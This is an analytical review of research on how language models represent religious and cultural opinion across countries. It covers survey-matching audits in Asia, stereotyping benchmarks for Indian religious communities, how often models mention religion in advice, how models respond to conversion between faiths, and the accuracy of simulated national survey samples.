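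These scores average over 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life, and only 12 of the questions are classed under religion. On that topic, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, were closest to conservatives, although both were closest to liberals overall. The scores therefore reflect the general opinions of religious Americans more than their religious beliefs.

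Other researchers soon looked beyond the United States. As Nguyen and Ahmad summarise this work, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models represented some countries' opinions poorly even when the prompt named the country. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to psychological tests were outliers in cross-cultural data and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries, where the models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

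The map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, reduces ten survey measures to two coordinates. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the measures as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, and two indices of political priorities and personal autonomy. Only one of these mentions God, and a position near the English-speaking countries is also ambiguous about religion because the United States, as *Measuring the Machine* describes it, is more religious than other industrial democracies but just as committed to self-expression.

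In Nguyen and Ahmad's 2026 replication of the map, all ten models fell on the self-expression side, but they were scattered along the other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values and includes religion. On that axis, where zero is close to the average country, GPT-4o-mini scored −1.72 and Mistral-7B −1.51, both on the traditional side. GPT-4o (0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.39) were near the middle, and two small Chinese models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored above 3.7, far towards the secular end. Four of the ten were more traditional than the average country. "Western" fairly describes the models' answers about autonomy and tolerance, but the map does not support calling their default answers uniformly secular.

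### Looking for the model's nearest neighbours in Asia

To see whose answers a model gives, Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, looked for the real people who answered most like it in Pew's surveys of India and of eleven other Asian countries and territories. They tested ten small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction training.

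They first separated questions about a respondent's background, such as age and caste, from questions about beliefs and attitudes. They put the second kind to each model in English, took the option with the highest probability, repeated this with paraphrased questions and five random seeds, and kept the most frequent answer. Each model ended up with one answer per question, like a completed questionnaire. They then compared it with every real questionnaire by Hamming distance:

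Hamming distance = number of questions answered differently / number of questions compared

If a model and a respondent disagree on 30 of 100 questions, the distance between them is 0.30. A one-step disagreement, such as "very important" against "somewhat important", counts as much as a complete one. For India, the researchers took the 1,000 respondents nearest the model, out of 29,999, and noted their most common age group, sex, religion and other traits. Elsewhere they took the nearest 100.

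In India, almost every model's answers matched the same profile, a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44 from the General caste category (castes not officially listed as disadvantaged), with a high-school education and living in the rural north. Instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 matched the west of India instead of the north. The matching profile was Muslim in Indonesia and Malaysia, and Buddhist in Japan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Cambodia, Singapore and Sri Lanka. Shankar and colleagues conclude that most open models match a single homogeneous profile in each country, and warn that this could promote a dominant worldview at the expense of minorities.

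### Does the method favour the majority?

The religious makeup of the Indian sample, which was 77% Hindu, largely determines which religion a model's profile matches. If a model's answers had nothing to do with religion, its 1,000 nearest respondents would be close to a random draw, with about 770 Hindus among them, and its profile would be Hindu. Another religion could replace it only if the Hindu share fell to half or less. Even a model closest to Jains, with all 109 Jains in the survey among its nearest 1,000 respondents, would almost certainly have a Hindu profile.

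The same applies to the rest of the profile. A split of 501 men and 499 women would produce a male profile. Age has several categories, so the most common one might include well under half of the thousand. The researchers also found the most common value of each attribute separately, so the nearest thousand may include few married Hindu men of that age, caste category and region, even though each part of the description is accurate.

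A subtler bias is that a model that gives the most popular answer to every question will be nearest to people who usually agree with the majority, and in a mostly Hindu country most of those people are Hindu. Shankar and colleagues also dropped any question that some respondents had not been asked. In a survey on religion, this probably removed questions put only to members of one faith, which are among the most useful for telling the faiths apart.

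The authors acknowledge part of the problem. They attribute the female profile in Vietnam to the larger number of women in the sample, warn that all the profiles reflect sampling biases, and say they use them only to compare models with each other. A better test would compare each group's share of the nearest respondents with its share of the whole sample. For example, if 90% of the nearest thousand were Hindu, that would be evidence of a tilt, while 77% would be evidence of no tilt.

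The South Korean result is the most informative because group size cannot explain it. Most South Koreans in the survey had no religion, but the models' answers were typically closest to those of Buddhists over 60 in and around Seoul. These small models probably answered more religiously by default than a typical South Korean would, which would fit poorly with the idea of a secular bias everywhere.

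### A second audit, by topic

A year later, much the same team compared distributions of answers instead of individuals. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026) used Pew data from the same 12 countries and territories to test GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the weighted answers of real people, using representativeness, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

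The abstract says that the models generally match public opinion on broad social issues but "consistently fail" to represent religious views accurately. The main evidence is that representativeness falls from 95.2% on non-religious questions to 90.2% on religious ones for GPT-4o-mini, and from 94.6% to 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a yes-or-no question, 90% means that the model's split is 10 percentage points away from the public's, which is a real error but hardly a failure to represent a population.

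The paper's own breakdown by topic weakens the comparison further.

| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious questions | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Religion was not the lowest-scoring topic for either model, although Shankar and colleagues write that it was. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions, and Gemini did slightly worse on the miscellaneous non-religious ones. The headline figures for non-religious questions are also identical to those for government and politics, the topic on which both models scored highest. An average over all three non-religious groups would be lower, so the paper seems to have compared religion only with the models' best topic, and religion's scores look ordinary next to those for the other two groups.

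The other measures showed almost no drop. On religious questions, GPT-4o-mini's Jensen-Shannon divergence was lower by 0.004, a trivial improvement, and its Hellinger distance was higher by 0.008. Gemini improved on both, by 0.018 and 0.019. The number of answer options may explain the disagreement. If a model puts 10% of its answers one step away from where they belong, it loses 10 points of representativeness on a yes-or-no question but only 3.3 on a four-point scale. The other two measures don't depend on the length of the scale. Religious questions with fewer options would then score lower on representativeness even if the model's errors were no larger.

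A bigger difficulty is that the researchers counted a question as religious only if its text contained the word "religion" or "religious". A question on whether God exists, whether karma is real or what happens after death would count as non-religious unless it used one of those words. The 90% figure therefore mostly describes questions about religion as a social category, such as how important it is or how its followers should treat each other. The study does not separately measure the models' accuracy on belief itself.

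For the open models, the paper reports representativeness above 91% on non-religious questions and "significant misrepresentation" of religion and identity, especially in East and Southeast Asia. Llama 3.2 1B did badly in Taiwan, with a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.88 in English, meaning its answers hardly overlapped with those of real people. However, very small models like this one often favour one answer letter regardless of the question. On this evidence, the abstract's claim fits Llama in Taiwan much better than it fits GPT-4o-mini or Gemini.

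### Asking in the local language

If a model's default answers come from mostly English training text, asking in the language of the survey might bring them closer to local opinion. Shankar and colleagues hired translators for the 2026 study because Pew publishes the questions and options only in English. About 70% of them were native speakers, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion or through a senior bilingual reviewer.

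They report exact results for three combinations of model and place, all for religious questions.

| Model, place and language | Jensen-Shannon, English → local | Hellinger, English → local |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea, Korean | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |

Sinhala prompts reduced Gemma's divergence by about a third, while Korean and Chinese prompts reduced the other two models' divergence by less than a tenth. But Hellinger distance, a similar measure, fell slightly in one case and not at all in the other two. Each model was paired with a different country, so the larger reduction for Sri Lanka could be due to Gemma, Sinhala or the Sri Lankan questions.

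The paper describes these results inconsistently. Its results section says that local-language prompts "consistently" reduce the problem. Its discussion says that the gaps persist in local languages and sometimes grow, but later says that a local language can sometimes help. The reported Jensen-Shannon figures support a modest improvement for these three pairs and include no case of a gap growing, but they are too few to show that the improvement is general.

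Even if asking in Sinhala clearly improved the answers, the model may have learned different opinions from Sinhala text, or it may only have inferred which country the question is about. A question in Sinhala indicates that the person asking probably lives in Sri Lanka, so it works partly as a persona prompt. The researchers also found that an English prefix such as "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name moved the answers towards those of the population.

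### Which Indian communities get the negative descriptions

The abstract also says that models misrepresent religious minorities especially. The survey scores cannot settle this because they compare models with whole countries, so the evidence comes from tests of stereotyping. In one of them, IndiBias, a model judges which of two scenarios involving Indian religious identities is more plausible. The researchers used many such choices to calculate two Elo ratings for each community, one for negative scenarios and one for positive ones. Elo is the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They then subtracted the positive rating from the negative one. A result above zero means that the model found negative descriptions of the community relatively more plausible.

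For GPT-4o-mini, the differences were +28.9 for Shia Muslims, +23.3 for Sunni Muslims, +16.8 for Jains and +16.5 for Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India. The differences for Buddhists and Bahá'ís were slightly above zero. Hindus had the most favourable result, at −13.0, followed by Sufis at −10.1, Sikhs at −9.3, Christians at −5.0 and Bohra Muslims at −1.2.

Muslims of the two main branches clearly fared worst, which is consistent with older research. In 2021, Abid and colleagues found that 66% of GPT-3's continuations of a sentence about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions (cited in Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*). But the Indian results do not simply favour the majority over minorities, since Sikhs and Christians are small minorities too and fared better than Muslims. The differences also look modest. In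 chess, a lead of 29 Elo points means an expected score of about 54%, so if the benchmark uses the same scale, even the Shia result is a slight tilt. The paper gives no margin of error for any of these figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed broadly similar trends, including a tilt against Sunnis.

Other tests in the same paper were less alarming. On pairs of sentences about religious groups in six languages, GPT-4o-mini chose the less stereotyped one about 92% of the time and Gemini about 68%, though many of Gemini's answers were unusable. On a Korean test of bias, GPT-4o-mini did about as well on religious questions as on the whole test. It answered 62.5% of the religious questions correctly when the text left the answer unclear, against 61.1% of all questions, and 95.0% against 96.1% when the text settled it. The evidence that models treat Indian communities unequally therefore comes mainly from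 one benchmark and from GPT-4o-mini, which was already an old model when the study appeared.

### How often models bring up religion in advice

People rarely encounter a chatbot's religious defaults through survey questions. ChatGPT receives about 70 million enquiries about religion each week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Many more users ask about grief, marriage or guilt without mentioning religion. Santurkar and colleagues warned in 2023 that multiple-choice results might not apply to such conversations.

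Two studies from May 2026 examined free-text answers from much newer models than those in the Asian audits. Both come from a consortium of researchers at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all religiously affiliated American universities. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, on 150 questions that did not mention religion, such as how to forgive someone or whether friends may lie to each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 27, judged whether each answer referred, even in passing, to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

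The models mentioned religion in 8.4% of answers on average. For a human comparison, the researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the figures by topic:

| Topic | Americans expecting religion | Model answers mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
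| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

The gap is wide, but the researchers selected for it. They first told the models that filtered real chat transcripts to keep only questions where religion probably should be part of a good answer. They later narrowed 343 questions to the 150 on which human expectations and model answers differed most. The figures therefore show that models leave religion out of their answers to many questions where Americans would expect it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

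The human standard is also less firm than the percentages suggest. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which may differ from what they want from a chatbot. The average rating was around 3 on a five-point scale, labelled "maybe". Participants who were more religious expected more religion, but even the non-religious gave moderate ratings. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between human expectations and model behaviour was 0.257. This figure does not depend on the choice of the final 150 questions and is probably the study's best evidence that models do not bring up religion where people would.

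A GPT-5.4 answer published as an example of one with no religious content ends by suggesting a talk with a "spiritual advisor", which seems to count as a religious leader under the study's rules. The paper's abstract and results also conflict on which topics have the most omissions. The abstract says that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones such as grief. But in the results, as in the Axios figures, grief is among the topics with the most mentions, and questions of ethics and purpose are among those with the fewest.

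Wingate and colleagues suggest that the omissions occur because developers' safety policies and incentives favour secular or therapeutic advice, rather than because of hostility to religion. They also acknowledge that frequent religious suggestions could feel like proselytising. All the participants were Americans, so the study does not show what people in Lagos or Jakarta would expect, though expectations there would probably be higher.

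### Which faiths models favour

When a user does raise religion, the models respond to different faiths differently. Israelsen and colleagues wrote to 20 models as someone who had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. With 14 religious and non-religious identities there are 14 × 13 = 182 such changes, so every conversion also appeared in reverse. GPT-5.4 rated all 3,640 responses from 1 for strong discouragement to 7 for strong encouragement. For each religion, the researchers then calculated:

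Directional preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

A model that is equally warm, or equally cautious, about all conversions would score zero for every religion, but none of the models did. Averaged over the models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism had the highest scores, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. The odds that a response encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 103% higher for atheists. The odds that a response encouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses were 67% lower than for Catholicism.

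All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses, but they showed no broad agreement on nine of the 14 identities. Buddhism averaged close to neutral only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured it. Hinduism, Judaism and both branches of Islam also averaged close to neutral. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, and the other models tended to encourage it. Grok 4.20 treated the religions most unequally.

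Such a difference may reflect relevant facts about a religion rather than prejudice. When models warned against joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, they cited the shunning of former members and failed prophecies, which are relevant to someone considering the step. Some religions do not seek converts, and a helpful answer would say so. Israelsen and colleagues make this point and take no position on whether models should encourage or discourage conversion. Facts about the religion less easily explain why models differ on Buddhism, because those facts are the same whichever model a user asks.

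The ratings seem reasonably sound. Six people rated 28 of the responses, and their consensus agreed closely with GPT-5.4's scores. Rewording the user's message shifted the results without changing the overall pattern, although the researchers tried this with only three models and four identities. GPT-5.4 and the human raters disagreed most about answers that suggested combining two faiths, which the humans considered more encouraging than GPT-5.4 did. This could especially distort the scores for Hinduism, Buddhism and the Bahá'í faith, since models are more likely to present these as compatible with other beliefs.

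### What default answers reveal about simulation

The two studies from May 2026, which both included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, make it difficult to speak of a model's default religion. Models of this generation rarely mention religion to someone who asks about a failing marriage, which looks secular, but at least two-thirds of the models in the conversion study were more supportive of leaving atheism than of joining it. Both results may reflect politeness, if assistants avoid raising religion uninvited and respond politely when a user brings it up. Neither result shows how the same model would answer a survey question about whether God exists.

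Default answers matter because most users receive them, but they are much weaker as evidence about simulated respondents, partly because a model asked a question without a country must give one answer for all countries. In Pew's surveys, 97% of Indians and 42% of Japanese believe in God. If the model's probability of "yes" is anywhere between those figures, its errors for the two countries add up to 55 percentage points, so its average representativeness cannot exceed 0.725. Even a perfect simulator of Indians and Japanese would face this limit until a prompt specified whom to simulate. For the same reason, a high default score in one country may mean only that the country happens to resemble the model's usual answer.

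A model's default answers can still influence its simulations if a persona prompt fails to override them. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by prompting models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 American groups, including Protestants, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and atheists. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group in the prompt, but the improvement was small and similar for every group, so the groups a model represented worst by default remained the worst represented.

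In their 2025 audit, Shankar and colleagues found even less change when they told two versions of Llama 3.2 3B to answer the Indian survey as a member of each religion. The distance between the models' answers and those of that religion's real respondents hardly changed. When the models explained their choices in the persona of a Muslim, they added Arabic greetings and honorifics, but their opinions stayed largely the same.

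## Simulated national samples compared with real ones

Religious personas barely changed the answers of the small Llama models that Shankar and colleagues tested. Naming a country usually has a much larger effect, and several researchers have used this to simulate national samples and compare them with real ones. A good simulation would match each country's average and the distances between countries as well as their order, but so far models have done best on order.

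### Thirty European countries

The most detailed test is Wang's study of September 2026, which used Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two small models then about two years old. Wang drew 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and described each person to the models with up to 20 facts, such as age, schooling, income and political leaning, but not religion. The models answered 42 questions as that person would, on subjects from immigration to trust in the police. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones.

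To find out which facts mattered, Wang added and removed them in groups. The table gives Qwen's median correlation over the 42 questions.

| Facts in the prompt | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| All except country and region | 0.34 |

Qwen ranked countries as well when given only the country's name as it did with any longer profile. Adding education, occupation and income to a short profile made the rankings slightly worse, even on questions about income. The profile without a country still reached 0.34, probably because details such as the type of schooling are clues to where a person lives. A simple program trained to guess the country from these profiles was right 29% of the time, compared with 3% for always guessing the same country. Llama did worse than Qwen,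 with a median of 0.35 for the full profile, but tended to succeed and fail on the same questions as Qwen.

Wang also gave every profile the wrong country, for example changing a Spaniard to a Norwegian, and left the rest of the description the same. On questions whose scales run in the usual direction, the median correlation between Qwen's answers and those of people's real countries was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. A wrong name did worse than none, although the margin of error for that difference almost included zero. Qwen's answers clearly depended on the name, but when the name was wrong, they matched the named country hardly any better than the real one.

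The simulation matched the order of the countries much better than their levels or the distances between them. With the full profile, Qwen's averages were too high everywhere and only about 28% as spread out as the real ones. Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if order, levels and distances all match, had a median of 0.04.

The simple average of neighbouring countries predicted levels with less than a third of Qwen's typical error. Including national income per head reduced that error slightly further and raised the median correlation from 0.55 to 0.62. Qwen, given only a country name, predicted order about as well as the simple average did, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.55. A researcher who already has survey data from nearby countries would therefore gain little from either of these models, at least on these questions.

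### Rankings that came out backwards

Qwen's accuracy varied widely from question to question. Its country averages for trust in the police correlated at 0.82 with the real ones. The correlation was −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and −0.73 for whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt. On these two questions, the simulation tended to rate the more accepting European countries as less accepting.

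The answer scale is a more likely cause of the strong negative correlation than a lack of information about these countries, which would produce a correlation near zero. In the survey, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", and respondents see a card that says so. Wang's prompt gave only the numbers 1 to 5. If the model treated 5 as the strongest agreement, its simulated Dutch respondents would choose high numbers to express approval, and the analysis would count them as opponents. Of the 11 questions that Qwen ranked backwards, 10 had scales like this, on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about.

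Wang tested the explanation by repeating 22 of the questions with both ends of the scale labelled in words. Qwen's median correlation rose to 0.65, compared with 0.32 in a run with numbers only. With numbers only, adding the country's name had improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reversed ones. With the ends labelled, adding the name improved the rankings on all the ordinary questions and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones that Wang considered usable. Llama's results followed much the same pattern.

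The models' associations with each country were therefore roughly right, but the scale reversed them. A study using only the bare scale could easily have reported that language models had not learned European attitudes to homosexuality. Larger models may infer the direction of a scale more reliably, but Wang did not test any.

### The one question on religion

Only one of Wang's 42 questions concerned religion, and it asked how often people attend services, not what they believe. Qwen gave nearly the same answer for everyone. Its country averages differed so little that they failed a reliability check, and Wang treats the result as uninterpretable. Within countries, the average correlation between simulated and real attendance was between −0.06 and 0.02 in all four combinations of model and prompt.

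An earlier version of the profile, which included how often each person attended services, suggests what went wrong. The model only had to turn that fact into a number, but Qwen's answers had a correlation of −0.37 with the real ones. The attendance scale runs from 1 for every day to 7 for never, and Qwen seems to have given high numbers to people who went often.

Both models also do poorly on a general test of simulating human answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming an even spread of answers. Qwen 2.5-7B scored 6.4 and Llama 3.1-8B scored −0.15, while the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Daryani and colleagues asked much stronger models for percentages, and those models placed most countries close to their real positions. Wang's figures therefore probably understate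 how accurate the best models of late 2026 can be. It is less clear whether those models also depend so heavily on the country's name.

### Differences too large and too small

Wang's simulated countries were too alike. Chae and colleagues, also in September 2026, found that simulated countries differed too much or too little depending on the prompt. They used Gemma 3 4B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B to simulate people in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States answering six World Values Survey questions about respect for authority, happiness, trust in others, abortion, petitions and national pride. When the prompt gave only a person's country, the divergence between simulated countries was 184% to 461% of the real level. When it gave a long, detailed profile, the divergence was 14% to 28% of the real level.

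The table shows how far each country's answers were from the average of all six, for real people and for Qwen3.5-27B. A higher number means the country's answers were more distinctive.

| Country | Real people | Country only | Detailed profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.004 |
| Germany | 0.020 | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| India | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.004 |
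| Kenya | 0.027 | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| United States | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

On this measure, the country-only prompt made Kenya look more than six times as distinctive as it is, while the detailed profiles made it look about a fifth as distinctive. But the detailed profiles did far better by the usual standard, reducing Qwen3.5-27B's average Jensen-Shannon error from 0.247 to 0.085.

Both results can be true because real countries overlap so much. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer "yes" to a question. A model that always gives each country's majority answer would put them at 100% and 0%. A model that did not distinguish between the countries might put both at 50%. The majority-answer model has an error of 0.24 and exaggerates the divergence between the countries more than fortyfold. The 50% model has an error of only 0.007, but it removes the difference that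 a comparative researcher wants to study.

The prompts probably contributed to these extremes. The country-only prompt asked a model 300 times to be "an average human being" from, say, Kenya, which does little to encourage varied answers. The detailed profiles differ, so they help to reproduce the spread of opinion within a country, but they were all drawn from one list, which may have reduced the differences between countries.

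Even a total close to 100% can be misleading. When Chae and colleagues used short character sketches instead, Gemma 3 4B scored 99% only because its errors cancelled out. It portrayed Kenya as almost twice as distinctive as it really is, and India as about a third as distinctive.

Other research suggests that naming a country in the prompt produces simulated national averages that are too similar. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), answers given as a "typical person" fell in the Catholic European part of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way to that country's real position. Wang similarly found that Qwen's country averages were only 22% as spread out as the real ones when the prompt gave little more than the country.

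This does not necessarily contradict the exaggeration that Chae and colleagues found, because they compared whole distributions, not averages. For example, real Kenyans might average 3 and real Germans 6 on a ten-point question about abortion, with people in both countries choosing every option. A model that answers 4 for every Kenyan and 5 for every German shrinks the gap between the averages from three points to one, but it exaggerates the difference between the distributions, because the two groups no longer share any answers. A paper that reports "exaggerated" or "reduced" cultural differences therefore needs to specify whether it compared averages or distributions.

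### Africa, the Middle East and Latin America

Africa, the Arab world and Latin America have long-running regional surveys, but researchers have rarely compared simulated samples with them. The benchmark by Hu and colleagues is the main exception. It includes the Afrobarometer, whose ninth round covered 39 African countries, and Latinobarómetro, its Latin American counterpart. The best models did relatively well on Afrobarometer questions. However, the benchmark's main test treats each survey's respondents as one population, so it measures how well a model predicts the answers of Africans as a whole but not how well it predicts differences between countries such as Ghana and Morocco.

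Another part of the benchmark covers groups defined by a single characteristic, such as age or religion, in five large surveys, including both barometers. For these groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put about 18% of answers on the wrong options, compared with 36% for an even spread across the options. Models lost the most accuracy when religious practice defined the group. All the questions were in English, so the benchmark does not show how the models would do in Hausa or Spanish.

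*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides some evidence from the WVS for individual African countries. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia, as well as Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Indonesia and five Western countries. Each model answered six questions in the role of real WVS respondents, using profiles of about 60 words that included the person's religious identity.

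One WVS question is whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The real averages were 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. Within each country, GPT-4o gave the same answer for everyone. Ziaei also trained Tulu 3 70B, an open model, further on other WVS questions, and this version answered "never" for all 1,544 people. "Never" was also the most common human answer, so the model was right about many individuals but missed every difference between countries.

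Ziaei attributes the uniform answers to post-trained models' tendency to give socially approved responses to moral questions. GPT-4o still retained some of the differences between countries. When Ziaei had it state the percentage of people who would choose each answer and then sampled from those percentages, variation returned, but individual predictions became less accurate by 12 percentage points. The further-trained Tulu model also made Nigerians' answers much too similar, keeping 11% of their real spread over the six questions, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries.

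*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) has the widest coverage, with Gallup data from 125 countries. Survey respondents estimated what share of people in their country would give money to fight climate change, and Powdthavee and Geiger asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to predict the figure for each country. Because the models estimated national figures directly instead of answering as individuals, the study tests their knowledge of countries more than their ability to simulate people.

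Given only a country's name, Claude was off by 7.6 percentage points on average and Gemini by 13. With social, economic and survey data about each country, Claude's error fell to about 5 points, similar to that of an ordinary regression using such data. All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and countries where fewer people use the internet. Wealth or internet access explained between about a tenth and a quarter of the variation in error.

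*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared 189,696 simulated profiles with a survey in Chile. Accuracy exceeded 90% on questions about trust but varied considerably between questions. In Europe, trust in institutions was also among the topics Qwen simulated most accurately. But high accuracy is easy to reach on a question that most people answer the same way. Results from one country also cannot show whether a model would rank Chile correctly against Peru.

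There is even less evidence from the Middle East. *Beyond WEIRD* compared real and simulated participants in the United States and two non-Western countries, one of them Saudi Arabia, on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. A student dissertation, *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, compared 600 real people in the United States and Egypt with 18 simulated datasets from GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Tests against the Arab Barometer, the region's main comparative survey, are hard to find. There is too little evidence to say whether models can rank Arab countries by religious belief, and there is not much more evidence for Africa or Latin America.

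### Knowledge of a country or a stereotype

When a simulated national average matches the real one, the model may have learned how people in that country answer surveys, or it may be repeating a national reputation that happens to be accurate. Agreement between models does not show which, because they learn from much of the same text. A widely shared reputation can also be wrong. Wang cites research on 49 cultures in which raters largely agreed about national character, but their view did not match the average personality of the people they described.

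Wang argues that the models applied a fixed assumption about each country instead of reconstructing its population. If the models had learned the actual survey results, their answers should have matched the levels and distances as well as the order, and adding relevant facts should not have made the rankings worse. Neither argument is conclusive. Small models often handle long prompts badly, so extra facts could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. A model might also have learned the real distances but use the numbers on a scale differently from people. Wang accepts that none of the experiments distinguishes accurate knowledge from stereotype.

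Powdthavee and Geiger swapped country names and found that the models' average errors changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that the models were reasoning from the data, not recalling facts about each country. But their prompts already stated how willing each country's people were to give money, so the models hardly needed the name. The result therefore need not conflict with the wrong-name experiment, and it does not show what a model does when given little more than a country's name, as in most simulated surveys.

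*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared the answers of 18 models with an American survey on policy issues. It found reasons to distrust the reasoning behind the models' answers. The results were also weak for subgroups and severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

For estimating a national average, an accurate stereotype is as useful as knowledge. But checking its accuracy requires a survey, and simulated samples would be most valuable where no survey exists. Wang suggests that models do best on topics with a large public literature, such as trust in institutions, and worse on private matters, such as how safe people feel after dark. Wang arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, and the reversed scales explain part of the same pattern.

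Questions about religion could provide a better test. A model could correctly rank Indonesia above Japan on religiosity from reputation alone, but it is less obvious that most Taiwanese adults believe in karma although few call religion very important. Questions on which a country's survey results differ from its reputation would separate the two explanations more clearly than an average over 42 mixed questions. The survey figures would also need to be published after the model's training data ended, to rule out recall.

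## Simulated individuals and religious subgroups

A simulation that gets a country's average right may still be wrong about most of its people. This is a problem for research on religion, which often concerns a group within a country, such as Singaporean Buddhists, or differences among that group's members. Models can describe the typical member of a religious group with some accuracy, though they do better with some groups than others. They are much worse at reproducing the differences among a group's members.

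### Predicting one person's answers

Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among similar people, and it beat all four of their language models on the WVS. The models received each person's country, age group, sex and education, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The models gave either a single answer or a probability for every option, in which case the most likely option counted as the prediction. The figures below show how often each model was right on the 16 questions and how far it was from the lookup table in percentage points.

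| Model | Single answer | Likeliest option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% (−21.8) | 26.9% (−13.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% (−15.2) | 27.7% (−11.1) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17.9% (−20.9) | 18.2% (−21.8) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 24.9% (−13.9) | 26.7% (−12.1) |

The second column leaves out replies that the researchers could not read as probabilities. If those replies count as wrong, Haiku falls to 16% and Llama 3.1-8B to 3%. On the American questions, the best model only tied with the lookup table, and an ordinary logistic regression that used the same facts about each person beat both, at 62.2%.

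The 11-point gap on the WVS probably makes Sonnet look worse than it is, because two forecasts on a ten-point scale can be similar overall but rank different answers first. Chen and colleagues also scored the full set of probabilities with a logarithmic measure. Converted to percentages, their results mean Sonnet typically gave a person's real answer a probability of about 15.3%, compared with 15.7% for the lookup table. The table had a clearer lead on the Brier score (0.74 against 0.81, where lower is better). Sonnet was therefore somewhat worse than the table and did not beat it on any measure.

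Two of the 16 questions concern religion. One asks how important God is in the respondent's life, and the other whether people depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Two more are moral questions about how justifiable it is to claim benefits one is not entitled to and to avoid paying a fare. The accuracy figures pool all 16 questions, so they do not show how well the models did on the question about God compared with, say, one about corruption. The profiles also left out religion, so a model had to guess how devout a person was from facts such as country and age.

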